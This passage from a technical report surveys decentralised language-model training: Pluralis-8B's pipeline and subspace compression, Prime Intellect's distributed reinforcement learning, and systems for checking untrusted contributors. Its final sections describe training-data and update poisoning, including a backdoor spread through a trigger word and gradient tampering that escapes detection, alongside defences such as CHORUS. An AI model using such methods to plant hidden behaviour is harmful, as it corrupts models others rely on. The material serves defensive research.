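4. A worker in the last stage computes the probabilities and the error.
5. The trainer visits the same workers in reverse order. Each one receives its original input again, together with a gradient that gives the effect of its output on the error. It repeats its calculation, works out the gradient for its own weights and keeps it, and returns a gradient for its input, which the trainer takes to the stage before.

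Once a stage's workers have together processed 2,048 passages, each updates its own copy of the layers with the gradients it has kept. The copies drift apart, so every 20 steps the workers average 5 per cent of their weights in the background.

Repeating the forward calculation in step 5 takes extra computing, but it lets a worker store nothing between the two visits, which makes the worker easy to replace. The second visit still has to go to the same worker. When Pluralis let any free worker in the stage handle it, in a test with a 1-billion-weight model, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher because the gradients came from slightly different weights. Each trainer handles one passage at a time and so occupies only one stage at a time, so Pluralis needed about 745 trainers to keep the workers busy.

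The flexible routing comes from *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary pipeline stops when any machine fails and otherwise runs at the speed of its slowest machine. SWARM instead builds a temporary route for each batch and moves machines from idle stages to overloaded ones. The researchers tested this in a simulation using 32 hours of records from cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Moving machines every five minutes kept throughput at 95.8 per cent of the best possible, compared with 82.7 per cent when machines stayed in their original stages.

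### Why larger models suffer less from slow links

Ryabinin and colleagues also noticed that the traffic grows more slowly than the work. Suppose the network represents each token by $d$ numbers, a quantity known as its width. Each boundary between stages then carries $d$ numbers per token in each direction. A layer, however, multiplies those numbers by matrices with about $12d^2$ entries in total. For a stage with $L$ layers,

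$$\frac{\text{work}}{\text{traffic}} \propto \frac{12\,L\,d^2}{d} = 12\,L\,d$$

Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between machines and quadruples the computation, so a card of the same speed has twice as long to transfer each number. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. The name comes from a simplified case in which the text and the layers are both $n \times n$ matrices, so traffic grows with the square of $n$ and computation with its cube.

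The experiment measured the effect on 12 servers, each with one graphics card running one layer of the model, connected at 500 megabits per second. The table shows the share of time the cards spent computing. A 100-millisecond delay is roughly that of a round trip between continents.

| Model | Width | No added delay | 100 ms delay | 200 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 18.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
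| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32.1% | 14.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3 scale | 12,288 | 82.1% | 60.2% | 48.5% |

The widest model kept its cards busy most of the time without any special compression. But very wide layers can again exceed a card's memory. One layer at GPT-3's width has about 1.8 billion weights, and its full training state would take 29 gigabytes, more than a 24-gigabyte card can hold. Agora reduces the memory needed on the card by keeping AdamW's running averages in the computer's main memory. Width also helps less with faster cards, which finish their work sooner and leave less time for the transfer.

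At the size of Pluralis-8B, the square-cube law alone does not bring communication time down to computation time. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one passage take up 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical worker in a middle stage needed about 0.28 seconds to process its batch. The model would have to be about twelve times as wide to close that gap through width alone.

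### Sending a hundredth of the numbers

The compression methods that work for data parallelism fail when a model is split into a pipeline. In data parallelism, the errors in compressed gradients partly average out across nodes, and error feedback recovers much of the rest later. In a pipeline, the compressed output of one stage is the input of the next, so the errors carry into every later layer. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried top-k selection and two other standard methods at hundredfold compression on an eight-layer model, which did not train successfully with any of them.

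Their alternative, developed at Pluralis, changes the network so that there is less to send. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to a running total for each token. The total is a list of $d$ numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with $d$ directions. Ramasinghe and colleagues made every layer do its adding within the same $k$ directions, using 40 out of 4,096. A person walking on a flat floor can describe any position with two numbers, because the height never changes. Likewise, $k$ numbers are enough to describe how far the running total has moved from its starting point:

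$$Z = (X - T)\,U, \qquad X = Z\,U^{\top} + T$$

Here $X$ holds the activations, with one row per token, and $T$ holds each token's fixed starting position, which the receiving machine can look up. The $k$ columns of $U$ are the shared directions, and every machine has a copy of $U$. The sender transmits only $Z$, and the receiver recovers $X$ exactly, because $X - T$ has no component outside those directions. The same calculation compresses the gradients sent back. Pluralis-8B used about 51 directions out of 5,120, which cut each message from 671 megabits to about 7, and the time to send it from 3.4 seconds to about 0.03.

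Pluralis describes the compression as lossless because no information is lost in transmission. However, a network restricted to a few directions may learn less than an unrestricted one. Ramasinghe and colleagues expect little harm, because AdamW tends to concentrate these parts of a network in a few directions anyway. They trained a model with 640 million weights on 12 billion tokens and measured its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The compressed model scored 12.53 and the uncompressed one 12.61. They also spread a model with 8 billion weights over 64 cards in four regions. It trained as fast as the same model in one region, while an uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

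Tests outside Pluralis are less favourable. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) trained compressed and uncompressed versions of models with 150 million to 1 billion weights on the same number of tokens. In the 150-million-weight model, subspace networks became sharply worse as compression rose from 2-fold to 16-fold, which is still far below 100-fold. Their own method, in which each boundary learns its own set of directions, did better, but its loss at 16-fold compression was up to about 0.08 higher than without compression. In a 150-million-weight model, the activations needed about 250 of their 1,024 directions to keep 99 per cent of their content.

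The optimiser probably explains part of the disagreement. Janson and colleagues mostly used Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW. Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, found that Muon trains faster but spreads what the network learns over more directions, which leaves less room for compression. Their design, from the company Macrocosmos, puts a small trainable compressor at each boundary and reaches 128-fold compression with no significant slowdown relative to an uncompressed model trained with AdamW. That comparison does not include the advantage lost by someone who could have used Muon in a data centre. However, Janson and colleagues also tested subspace networks with AdamW, and these degraded too. Their models were much narrower than those of Pluralis, which may also matter.

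### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis had tried this approach in an earlier public run, Node-0, which trained a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer cards. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that copies of the same stage exchanged compressed gradients at every step, and the exchanges failed so often that some nodes averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Slow new nodes also went to the front of the queue for work and held up the whole pipeline. Agora therefore puts new nodes at the back of the queue and occasionally averages weights instead of exchanging gradients.

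The run that followed lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Pluralis used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps and then admitted contributors, up to about 60 at a time. The 330 contributor nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new node spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up with the current weights before its work counted.

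Pluralis required each node to have 80 gigabytes of main memory, a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Fifty-five per cent of the nodes used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. Most of the others used workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. The median node had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a 703-megabit connection, so it was probably a server or a well-equipped workstation rather than an ordinary home computer.

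The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues divide this by the combined rated speed of all the graphics cards and get 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP, which is 63 per cent of the figure for a cluster of H100 chips training the similar Llama 3.1 8B. An H100 has a rated speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s), so about 26 of them in one building would have matched the whole network. The 4.2 figure leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the trainers. Low bandwidth was not the main reason for the gap, since nodes with more bandwidth did no more work. Nodes with longer network delays did up to 40 per cent less work, although they also tended to have weaker cards.

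Avraham and colleagues took measurements between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and their figures for each stage can be used to estimate how much of this computing came from strangers.

| Stage | Who ran the machines | Combined rated speed | Share of rated speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pluralis | 4,030 TFLOP/s | 38.9% |
| Five middle stages | Contributors, plus four Pluralis machines per stage | 27,658 TFLOP/s | 18.6–22.4% |
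| Last | Pluralis | 8,061 TFLOP/s | 36.0% |

Pluralis owned the machines in the first and last stages, which had 30 per cent of the run's rated speed but did about 44 per cent of the arithmetic because their cards were busier. It also owned roughly a quarter of the machines in the middle stages. If those did a quarter of the work there, Pluralis's machines did nearly 60 per cent of the arithmetic in the run. Contributors supplied a large share of the computing, but the run does not show that volunteers could have trained the model without Pluralis.

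### What the loss comparison measures

Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a reference model that they trained on identical machines in one cluster. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed higher by what they call a small margin, which they do not quantify. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, less than halfway through. It also used the same subspace compression and the same sparse averaging between copies. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of unreliable, mismatched machines, and the effect of the compression at this scale remains unmeasured. Training an uncompressed model with 8 billion weights on the same data would settle the dispute about quality, at least for AdamW.

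The final loss of 2.41 is a poor guide to how good the model could have been. Pluralis had planned to lower the learning rate gradually over 154,900 steps, enough to train on all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu once. The run ended at step 60,000 with the learning rate still at more than half its peak, and models usually improve noticeably as it falls towards zero.

The smaller experiments are more informative about unreliable machines. Avraham and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights, split into four stages, and slowed some connections until the fastest workers in a stage processed ten times as much text as the slowest. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines, even though workers joined 87 times and left 87 times. When the researchers added 36 workers with long network delays, the loss fell more slowly for a while. Seven of these workers failed to complete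 the averaging so often that they shut themselves down, and training then recovered.

In a second experiment all workers were equally fast, and the researchers deliberately interrupted the averaging by making some machines hang and others disconnect halfway through. Training slowed markedly while fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected workers completed each exchange, and it recovered after the faulty ones had gone. Pluralis therefore made workers leave the public run after two failures in any three rounds. Near step 40,000 of that run, many contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

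### Other ways to train part of a model

Pipelines can also be combined with the methods for rare synchronisation. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) proposes joining several small machines into one pipeline, with subspace compression between them, so that together they act as a single participant holding a full copy of the model. Owners of large servers and owners of single cards could then join the same run.

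*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives each pipeline stage its own training objective. Later stages don't have to send gradients back, so each stage can update its weights without waiting for the ones after it. This changes the basic training method more than compression does, because the network as a whole no longer learns from a single error at its output.

Mixture-of-experts models can also save memory. Each node trains only a few of the experts and periodically exchanges them with other nodes, so it needs far less room for gradients and running averages. Researchers have trained a model with 2 billion weights this way on 16 separate 48-gigabyte cards connected over the internet, and it performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar computing budgets.

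Pluralis has also extended its pipelines to training after pretraining. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) send only part of the activations in most steps and correct the resulting errors with occasional complete passes in the background. Over connections of about 200 megabits per second, compressing the pipeline traffic made training up to 9 times faster, and also compressing the exchanges between copies of the model raised this to more than 40 times. The adapted models matched those trained without compression.

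### Beyond eight billion weights

Training Pluralis-8B took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Avraham and colleagues argue from the square-cube law that larger models will be easier to train over the internet, but this rests on a calculation of traffic and has not been tested. Larger models would also be harder to train in some ways, because larger stages take longer to download when a node joins, and more stages mean more round trips for every passage. The directory that the machines use to find one another also slowed about tenfold when contributors first joined.

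In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider mixed hardware and unreliable networks to be unsolved problems at the scale that broad participation would require. They add that university firewalls often block incoming connections, which Agora's workers must be able to accept. Their own system avoids this by having every site contact a central server, but they have tested it only on GPT-2 Medium and a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

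Pluralis-8B had an average of 1.2 billion weights per stage. At that rate, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need roughly 550 stages and, with 15 copies of each, more than 8,000 machines at once. Pluralis-8B used about 100 machines, and the longest pipeline in Pluralis's 2025 experiments had 32 stages. Cards with more memory would shorten the pipeline. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. Its stages would do less computation for each number they received, so they would benefit less from the square-cube law than the stages of a conventional model of the same size.

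## Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Pretraining is hard to distribute across scattered machines because each machine computes updates to weights that all the machines share. The reinforcement learning that follows consists mostly of generating text, which machines can do separately, so it is easier to distribute over the internet.

### Learning from scored attempts

A round starts with a task that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes several attempts, and the checker scores each one, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In GRPO, a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the influence of an attempt depends on how far its score $r_i$ lies above or below the average $\bar r$ of the $G$ attempts at the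 same task. Without the limits that keep updates from growing too large, the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p_w(y_i)$$

Here $p_w(y_i)$ is the probability the model gives to attempt $y_i$, and $\nabla \log p_w(y_i)$ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 receive the same score, they all differ from the average by zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

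### Why most of the work can be spread

Attempts do not depend on one another, so the machines that generate them never need to exchange data with each other. Each machine sends back little more than text, and 10,000 tokens at four bytes each come to 40 kilobytes. Generating also needs less memory than training, because the machine stores the weights but no gradients or running averages. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, whereas its full training state would take 512 gigabytes. *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's launch announcement, says that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which have 96 gigabytes between them, was enough to contribute to a run of that size.

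Most of the machine time goes into generation, even though computing the gradients for a passage takes twice as much arithmetic as running it forward through the network, according to Epoch AI. A model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each, so the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Attempts that are useless for training add to the work. A model that solves a problem 98 per cent of the time gets all 16 attempts right about 72 per cent of the time, and the trainer can't use a group of attempts with identical scores. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which a 7-billion-weight model barely improved until they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard. In their main run they also discarded every group with identical scores and kept generating attempts until they had a full batch.

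Reinforcement learning also tolerates delay. An attempt written by a slightly older version of the model still has a valid score, and the trainer computes its gradient with the current weights. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its scores rose along the same path as in ordinary training even when the attempts were up to four versions old.

This tolerance depends on the training algorithm. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that when attempts could be up to eight versions old, scores collapsed under one method, GSPO, while another remained stable. In the final run, the researchers ignored any token whose probability under the trainer's model was less than half, or more than five times, what the generating machine had given it, and they considered this filter critical. Even with identical weights, the training and generating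 software can compute probabilities that differ by enough to crash a run after several days.

### One round of asynchronous training

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines generate attempts, wait for the weights to change, and then generate again. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets generation and training go on at the same time. Prime Intellect used it in the spring of 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. One round went as follows:

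1. Prime Intellect's training cluster finished a new version of the model and sent the 62 gigabytes of weights, in pieces, to a set of relay servers.
2. The contributors' machines, called workers, downloaded the pieces and checked the assembled file. Generation with older weights continued in the meantime.
3. Each worker looked up which training step still needed attempts. A formula based on the worker's address, the step and its earlier submissions chose the tasks, so that nobody could pick easy ones.
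4. The worker generated attempts, scored them and uploaded the results.
5. Prime Intellect's validators tested samples of the uploads to make sure that they came from the right model.
6. Once the cluster had 4,096 usable attempts, 16 for each of 256 tasks, it made eight small updates and published the next version.

In the first of the two main runs, distributing the weights took 14 minutes on average. Enough checked attempts for a batch arrived about 22 minutes later, and training on a batch took another 22 minutes. Done one after the other, these stages would have taken nearly an hour. Because they overlapped, the next batch was usually ready when the cluster needed it, but workers used weights at least two versions old.

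With a slow connection, chips therefore keep working but produce attempts from an older version of the model. The average download ran at about 590 megabits per second. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum for Pluralis-8B, the download would have taken 41 minutes, or nearly two training steps. Workers with much slower connections would have been of little use, because the relay servers kept only the last five versions and the system typically rejected attempts from outdated ones.

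### What INTELLECT-2 gained

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training. Contributors therefore supplied roughly 80 per cent of the total, a much larger share than in Pluralis-8B.

Shortly after the launch, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, counted only 18 contributors, spread across America, Australia and Northern Europe. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 by name, at least one of whom appears to be an author of the paper. Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800. If both figures are about right, the average contributor ran more than 40 nodes, so ownership of the machines was less scattered than the node count suggests.

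The starting point was QwQ-32B, an openly published reasoning model from Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of each test that the two models got right.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

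These gains are slight. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so even the largest improvement is worth less than one question. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, and the drop on IFEval to their use of only maths and coding tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not train the same model on the same tasks in one cluster, so the run does not show how much scattering the machines affected the results. Their evidence that delay is harmless comes from the much smaller model.

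The run's second aim, to let users set how long the model thinks, largely failed. The score included a penalty of 0.0003 for every token above or below a target length, so an answer 1,000 tokens off target lost 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being correct. The penalties fell too slowly for the model to learn to keep to its target. The launch announcement had also presented length targets as a way to use mixed hardware, with slower machines given short targets so that all would finish at about the same time.

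### What stayed with the operator

Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining. Prime Intellect chose the 285,000 tasks, about nine-tenths of them maths problems, and wrote the scoring rules. It made every change to the weights on its own cluster, and it ran the validators, the relay servers and the orchestrator, a program that invited workers and assigned them jobs. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that the orchestrator was a potential single point of failure and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system. They had considered letting workers share weights directly, but this would have exposed the workers' internet addresses and made them easier to attack.

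Updating the weights is the hardest of these jobs to decentralise because, like pretraining, it needs gradients, large memory and synchronisation. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest training several copies on different kinds of task and merging them, either at the end or repeatedly with DiLoCo, but they had not tried this. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) develops a method that needs no central server for a related kind of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is preferred. Each node trains its own copy on its own data and exchanges information only with its neighbours. Learning from pairs makes the gradients noisier, and differences between the copies distort them further, so existing guarantees for decentralised learning do not apply directly.

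### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips. The model is a mixture of experts with 106 billion weights, built on a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. During reinforcement learning, 16 servers updated the weights and 44 generated attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues had expected generation to take a growing share of the computing. This ratio of under three to one shows no sign of that, though it compares the number of servers rather than the amount of computation.

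Neither Senghaas and colleagues nor the release announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, explains why the company went back to one cluster. Speed is one possible reason. New weights reached the generating machines as soon as they were ready, even in the middle of an attempt, and without this each step took more than twice as long. But slower transfers would not obviously have ruled out training over the internet. At 16 bits per weight, the model is 212 gigabytes, which would take about 48 minutes to download at INTELLECT-2's average speed. A training step took 25 minutes, so attempts would have been about two versions older, and the run accepted attempts up to eight versions old.

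The tasks may have been a bigger obstacle. INTELLECT-2's workers ran model-written code on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that tasks requiring access to files would need stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3's training included repairing real software projects, which involved running commands and editing files. Prime Intellect ran this code in thousands of isolated environments on its own servers and stored more than 20,000 prepared copies of software projects for them. The weights alone would have filled nine 24-gigabyte cards, compared with three for INTELLECT-2. Since the company offers the same training system to customers, it also had a commercial reason to demonstrate it in the setting most of them would use.

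INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 82.0 for Z.ai's own finished model from the same base. This margin is larger than INTELLECT-2's over QwQ-32B, but it is weak evidence about the effect of location, because INTELLECT-3 started from a base model and also went through extensive fine-tuning.

Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run, and expected the success of INTELLECT-3 to open the way for larger ones. No headline on Prime Intellect's blog from August 2025 to June 2026 announced such a run, and the 2026 headlines mostly concern its commercial training platform, tasks and evaluations. Research on the method has continued. For example, *AuroraRL* (2026) presents a system for reinforcement learning over a decentralised network that is designed to be fast, low-cost and tolerant of failures.

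Volunteers contributed indirectly to INTELLECT-3. Its programming tasks drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million worked solutions that contributors had generated on scattered machines in mid-2025.

### Tasks and scoring rules as contributions

People without powerful chips can contribute to reinforcement learning by writing environments. An environment combines a set of tasks, the software the model uses to work on them, and the rules for scoring the result. A tax adviser, for example, could help write tasks that test whether a model applies the law correctly. In August 2025 Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public library where anyone can publish environments. By the time INTELLECT-3 was released in November, the library held more than 500 environments, some written for bounties.

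People who write scoring rules can influence a model more directly than people who lend it chips, because the rules determine which attempts the trainer reinforces. Mistakes in the rules matter for the same reason. Senghaas and colleagues found that their automatic maths checker marked a noticeable share of correct answers as wrong, so they had a second model review every rejection. If the checker marks one of the 4 correct attempts in the earlier example as wrong, the average score falls to about 0.19 and that attempt counts −0.19 instead of +0.75, so the update trains the model to avoid a correct solution.

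INTELLECT-3 is weak evidence that a crowd can supply good environments. Senghaas and colleagues used only a small part of the Hub, and all seven training environments they list were published under Prime Intellect's own account. The company adapted many of the tasks from public collections created by outsiders, but it chose which environments to use and adjusted the mix during training.

In Sequoia Capital's interview with two of the company's staff, *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown compares the platform to GitHub, where programmers share code. The accompanying summary calls building environments "the new data labeling". The two comparisons imply different positions for contributors. Data labellers normally receive a single payment and have no further say, and a bounty works in much the same way. Any developer can use a published environment, as with shared code, so its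 author does not depend on one operator to put it to use.

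## Checking and rewarding the work of strangers

In reinforcement learning, a program can check an attempt at a task that has a known answer. An update to a model's weights consists of billions of numbers, with no known correct values to compare them with, and the operator of an open training run has to accept such updates from strangers.

When a training run pays its participants, some will try to get paid without doing the work. A company that trains in its own cluster doesn't have this problem, though it still has to find and replace broken chips. A participant's node, or peer, might upload random numbers or copy another peer's update, which is easy when every peer can download all the updates, as in Covenant-72B. One person can also register several times and submit the same work under each name. Other peers do harm by accident, through faulty hardware or an outdated copy of the weights,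 and a few may want to ruin the model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B used a checking and payment system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its first live run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights. Gauntlet rewards the effect of an update, so peers are free to use faster software or extra data. A validator, which is a machine that holds the current model, measures the effect as a fall in loss:

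$$s(D) = L(w, D) - L(w - c\,\Delta,\, D)$$

Here $L(w, D)$ is the loss of the weights $w$ on the text $D$, and $\Delta$ is the peer's update. The step size $c$ is smaller than the real learning rate, because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many.

The validator measures this gain twice, once on a random sample of the training text and once on text the system assigned to that peer for the round. An update from an honest peer should help slightly more with the passages that peer has just trained on. The table shows one round with four peers, using invented numbers.

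| Peer | What it sent | Gain on random text | Gain on assigned text | Sign of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An honest update | 0.010 | 0.012 | + |
| B | A copy of A's update | 0.010 | 0.009 | − |
| C | An update in the wrong direction | −0.011 | −0.013 | − |
| D | An honest update with a hidden behaviour added | 0.010 | 0.012 | + |

C made the model worse and ranks last. B's copy works as well as the original on random text, but A never trained on B's assigned passages, so B's sign is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The validator therefore keeps a running average of the signs. If A's sign is positive in 80 per cent of tests, its average settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while B's settles near zero.

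The validator also ranks the tested peers by their gain on random text and updates each one's rating from the ranking, as in competitive games. It uses ranks because raw gains vary a great deal from round to round, even for the same peer. A peer's final score is its rating multiplied by its running average of signs. If A and B both had a rating of 25, A would score 15 and B about zero.

In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator then subtracted the lowest score from each peer's score and squared the result to set the payments. Squaring discourages people from splitting their machines among many identities. Suppose a peer with ten graphics cards scores 10 points above the lowest peer, while ten peers with one card each would score 1 point above it. The large peer receives a payment weight of 100, and the ten small ones would receive 10 in total.

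Checks that need less computation cover more of the peers in every round. The validator confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer's model is more than about three updates out of sync. Each failure cuts the peer's running average by a quarter, so three failures in a row leave 42 per cent of it.

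For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues also scaled the updates relative to their median size. With 20 contributors, an update 100 times larger than the rest would otherwise outweigh the other 19 combined, but after scaling it makes up about a twentieth of the average. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 had theirs added to the model. Part of the difference comes from the cap of 20 contributors and part from failed checks and poor updates, but we can't tell from these figures how many peers were cheating.

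### What a loss test can miss

Gauntlet is good at identifying peers that do less work. In a simulation, a peer that processed 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one that processed 400,000, and a peer whose weights were three rounds out of date soon fell behind in the ratings.

Sudden sabotage is harder to stop. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, validators could measure the gains of only five peers per round, but the average included 15 updates. At least ten updates therefore entered the model each round based only on their senders' earlier scores and the checks that take little compute. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could send one destructive update before its score fell, and that some malicious behaviour may escape detection.

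Peer D in the example is the most difficult case. Its update contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt includes a secret trigger. Ordinary training text does not contain the trigger, so the update lowers the loss as much as an honest one. The update is also normal in size, so scaling has no effect on it.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor spreads between nodes. Sixteen nodes fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights and repeatedly averaged their changes with their neighbours'. One attacker trained its copy to refuse any request that contained a chosen word. The worst-affected honest node never trained on a poisoned example, but it ended up refusing 78 per cent of such requests, compared with 5 per cent without an attacker. There was almost no sign of the attack in the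 first twelve rounds.

One attacker among 16 nodes is a similar share to one among Covenant-72B's 20 contributors, but the experiment is only a rough guide to pretraining, where peers change all the weights and train on far more text.

The same researchers developed a defence called CHORUS, in which nodes test their neighbours' updates by prompting the updated model. The prompt includes an example in which a request with an unusual word receives a refusal, followed by a similar request. A backdoored model is much more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal. Another test looks for refusal phrases that the attacker's model has memorised. All nodes that received the same update share their findings, and they decide the result of the prompting test by majority vote.

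The two tests missed 10 and 8 per cent of the attacker's updates when used alone, but none when used together. CHORUS cut the attack's average success among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent, while the nodes rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest updates. But both tests check for refusals. Detecting a backdoor that made a model write insecure code would require a different test, which the defenders would have to devise in advance.

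### Stricter checks and their costs

The most direct check is to repeat the work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, point out that duplicating everything takes up half the machines. Checking samples is cheaper. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking machines that run finished models, each node publishes a digital fingerprint of its results before a random draw decides which parts to audit. If checkers recompute 5 per cent of the pieces, a node that fakes 20 pieces escapes with probability

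$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable on average even at these odds, if a node caught faking a piece of work loses more than 20 times what it saved by faking it. But a deposit may not deter someone who wants to ruin the model, and Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks can do so within a few steps.

A method developed at Pluralis is designed for pipeline training, where errors pass from stage to stage. Trusted machines between the stages compare each worker's activations and gradients with a running average of what that stage has recently produced. They exclude a worker after five suspicious results or a single extreme one. The main experiment used a model with 600 million weights, and a quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious. Without an attack, the model's loss was 3.82.

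| Tampering | Malicious workers caught | Loss with checks | Loss without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients altered within their normal range | 79% | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
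| Signs flipped in 1% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The checks stopped every attack that would have wrecked the model. They missed reversed gradients entirely, probably because gradient entries scatter around zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the running average as an honest one. The missed attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, which Dolatabadi and colleagues consider limited damage. In Google's DiLoCo experiments, however, lowering the loss by about that much took more than three times as much computation. The two settings are only loosely comparable, but an undetected attacker could evidently waste a lot of other people's work.

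Detection was less reliable in larger models. In a model with 4 billion weights trained by 176 workers, the checks caught 69 per cent of the malicious workers. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, more than 60 per cent of the workers flagged by the checks were honest. The method also assumes that most workers in every stage are honest and that the first and last stages are run by trusted parties, as they were in Pluralis-8B.

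When peers exchange whole updates, an operator can replace the ordinary average with a method that resists outliers. One such method, Krum, selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Dolatabadi and colleagues added Krum and a related method to their system and found no significant effect on how well the model trained. These methods work best when honest updates resemble one another, but honest updates from different DiLoCo nodes are nearly perpendicular. When Biswas and colleagues adapted an outlier detector to their setting, it rejected over a third of the honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

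Cryptographic proofs need no honest majority. A machine produces a proof that it carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Producing the proof is slow, however. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one step took 17 to 31 seconds and checking it took about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, ten thousand steps would need roughly 47 to 87 hours of proving, even though the method trains only a small add-on to a fixed model.

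Proofs for training an entire network require far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites 882 seconds per step for an earlier system that trained VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. A step of Covenant-72B, a much larger model, took 40 seconds. An alternative is to prove only the result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a model reaches a claimed loss on text chosen by an auditor, and the computation they require does not depend on the number of training steps. With such a proof, nobody would need to trust whoever measured the loss, but a model with a backdoor could pass as easily as one without.

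Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. Some chips can run a program in a sealed environment and sign a statement of what they ran. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running language models this way on B200 chips was 1 to 3 per cent slower with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. Training can slow down more because chips have to encrypt the data they exchange. These measurements are relevant to Covenant-72B, whose peers used B200s, but not to the gaming cards that most Pluralis-8B contributors used. Participants would also have to trust the chip makers, and a sealed program can still train on poisoned text.

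### Pearl

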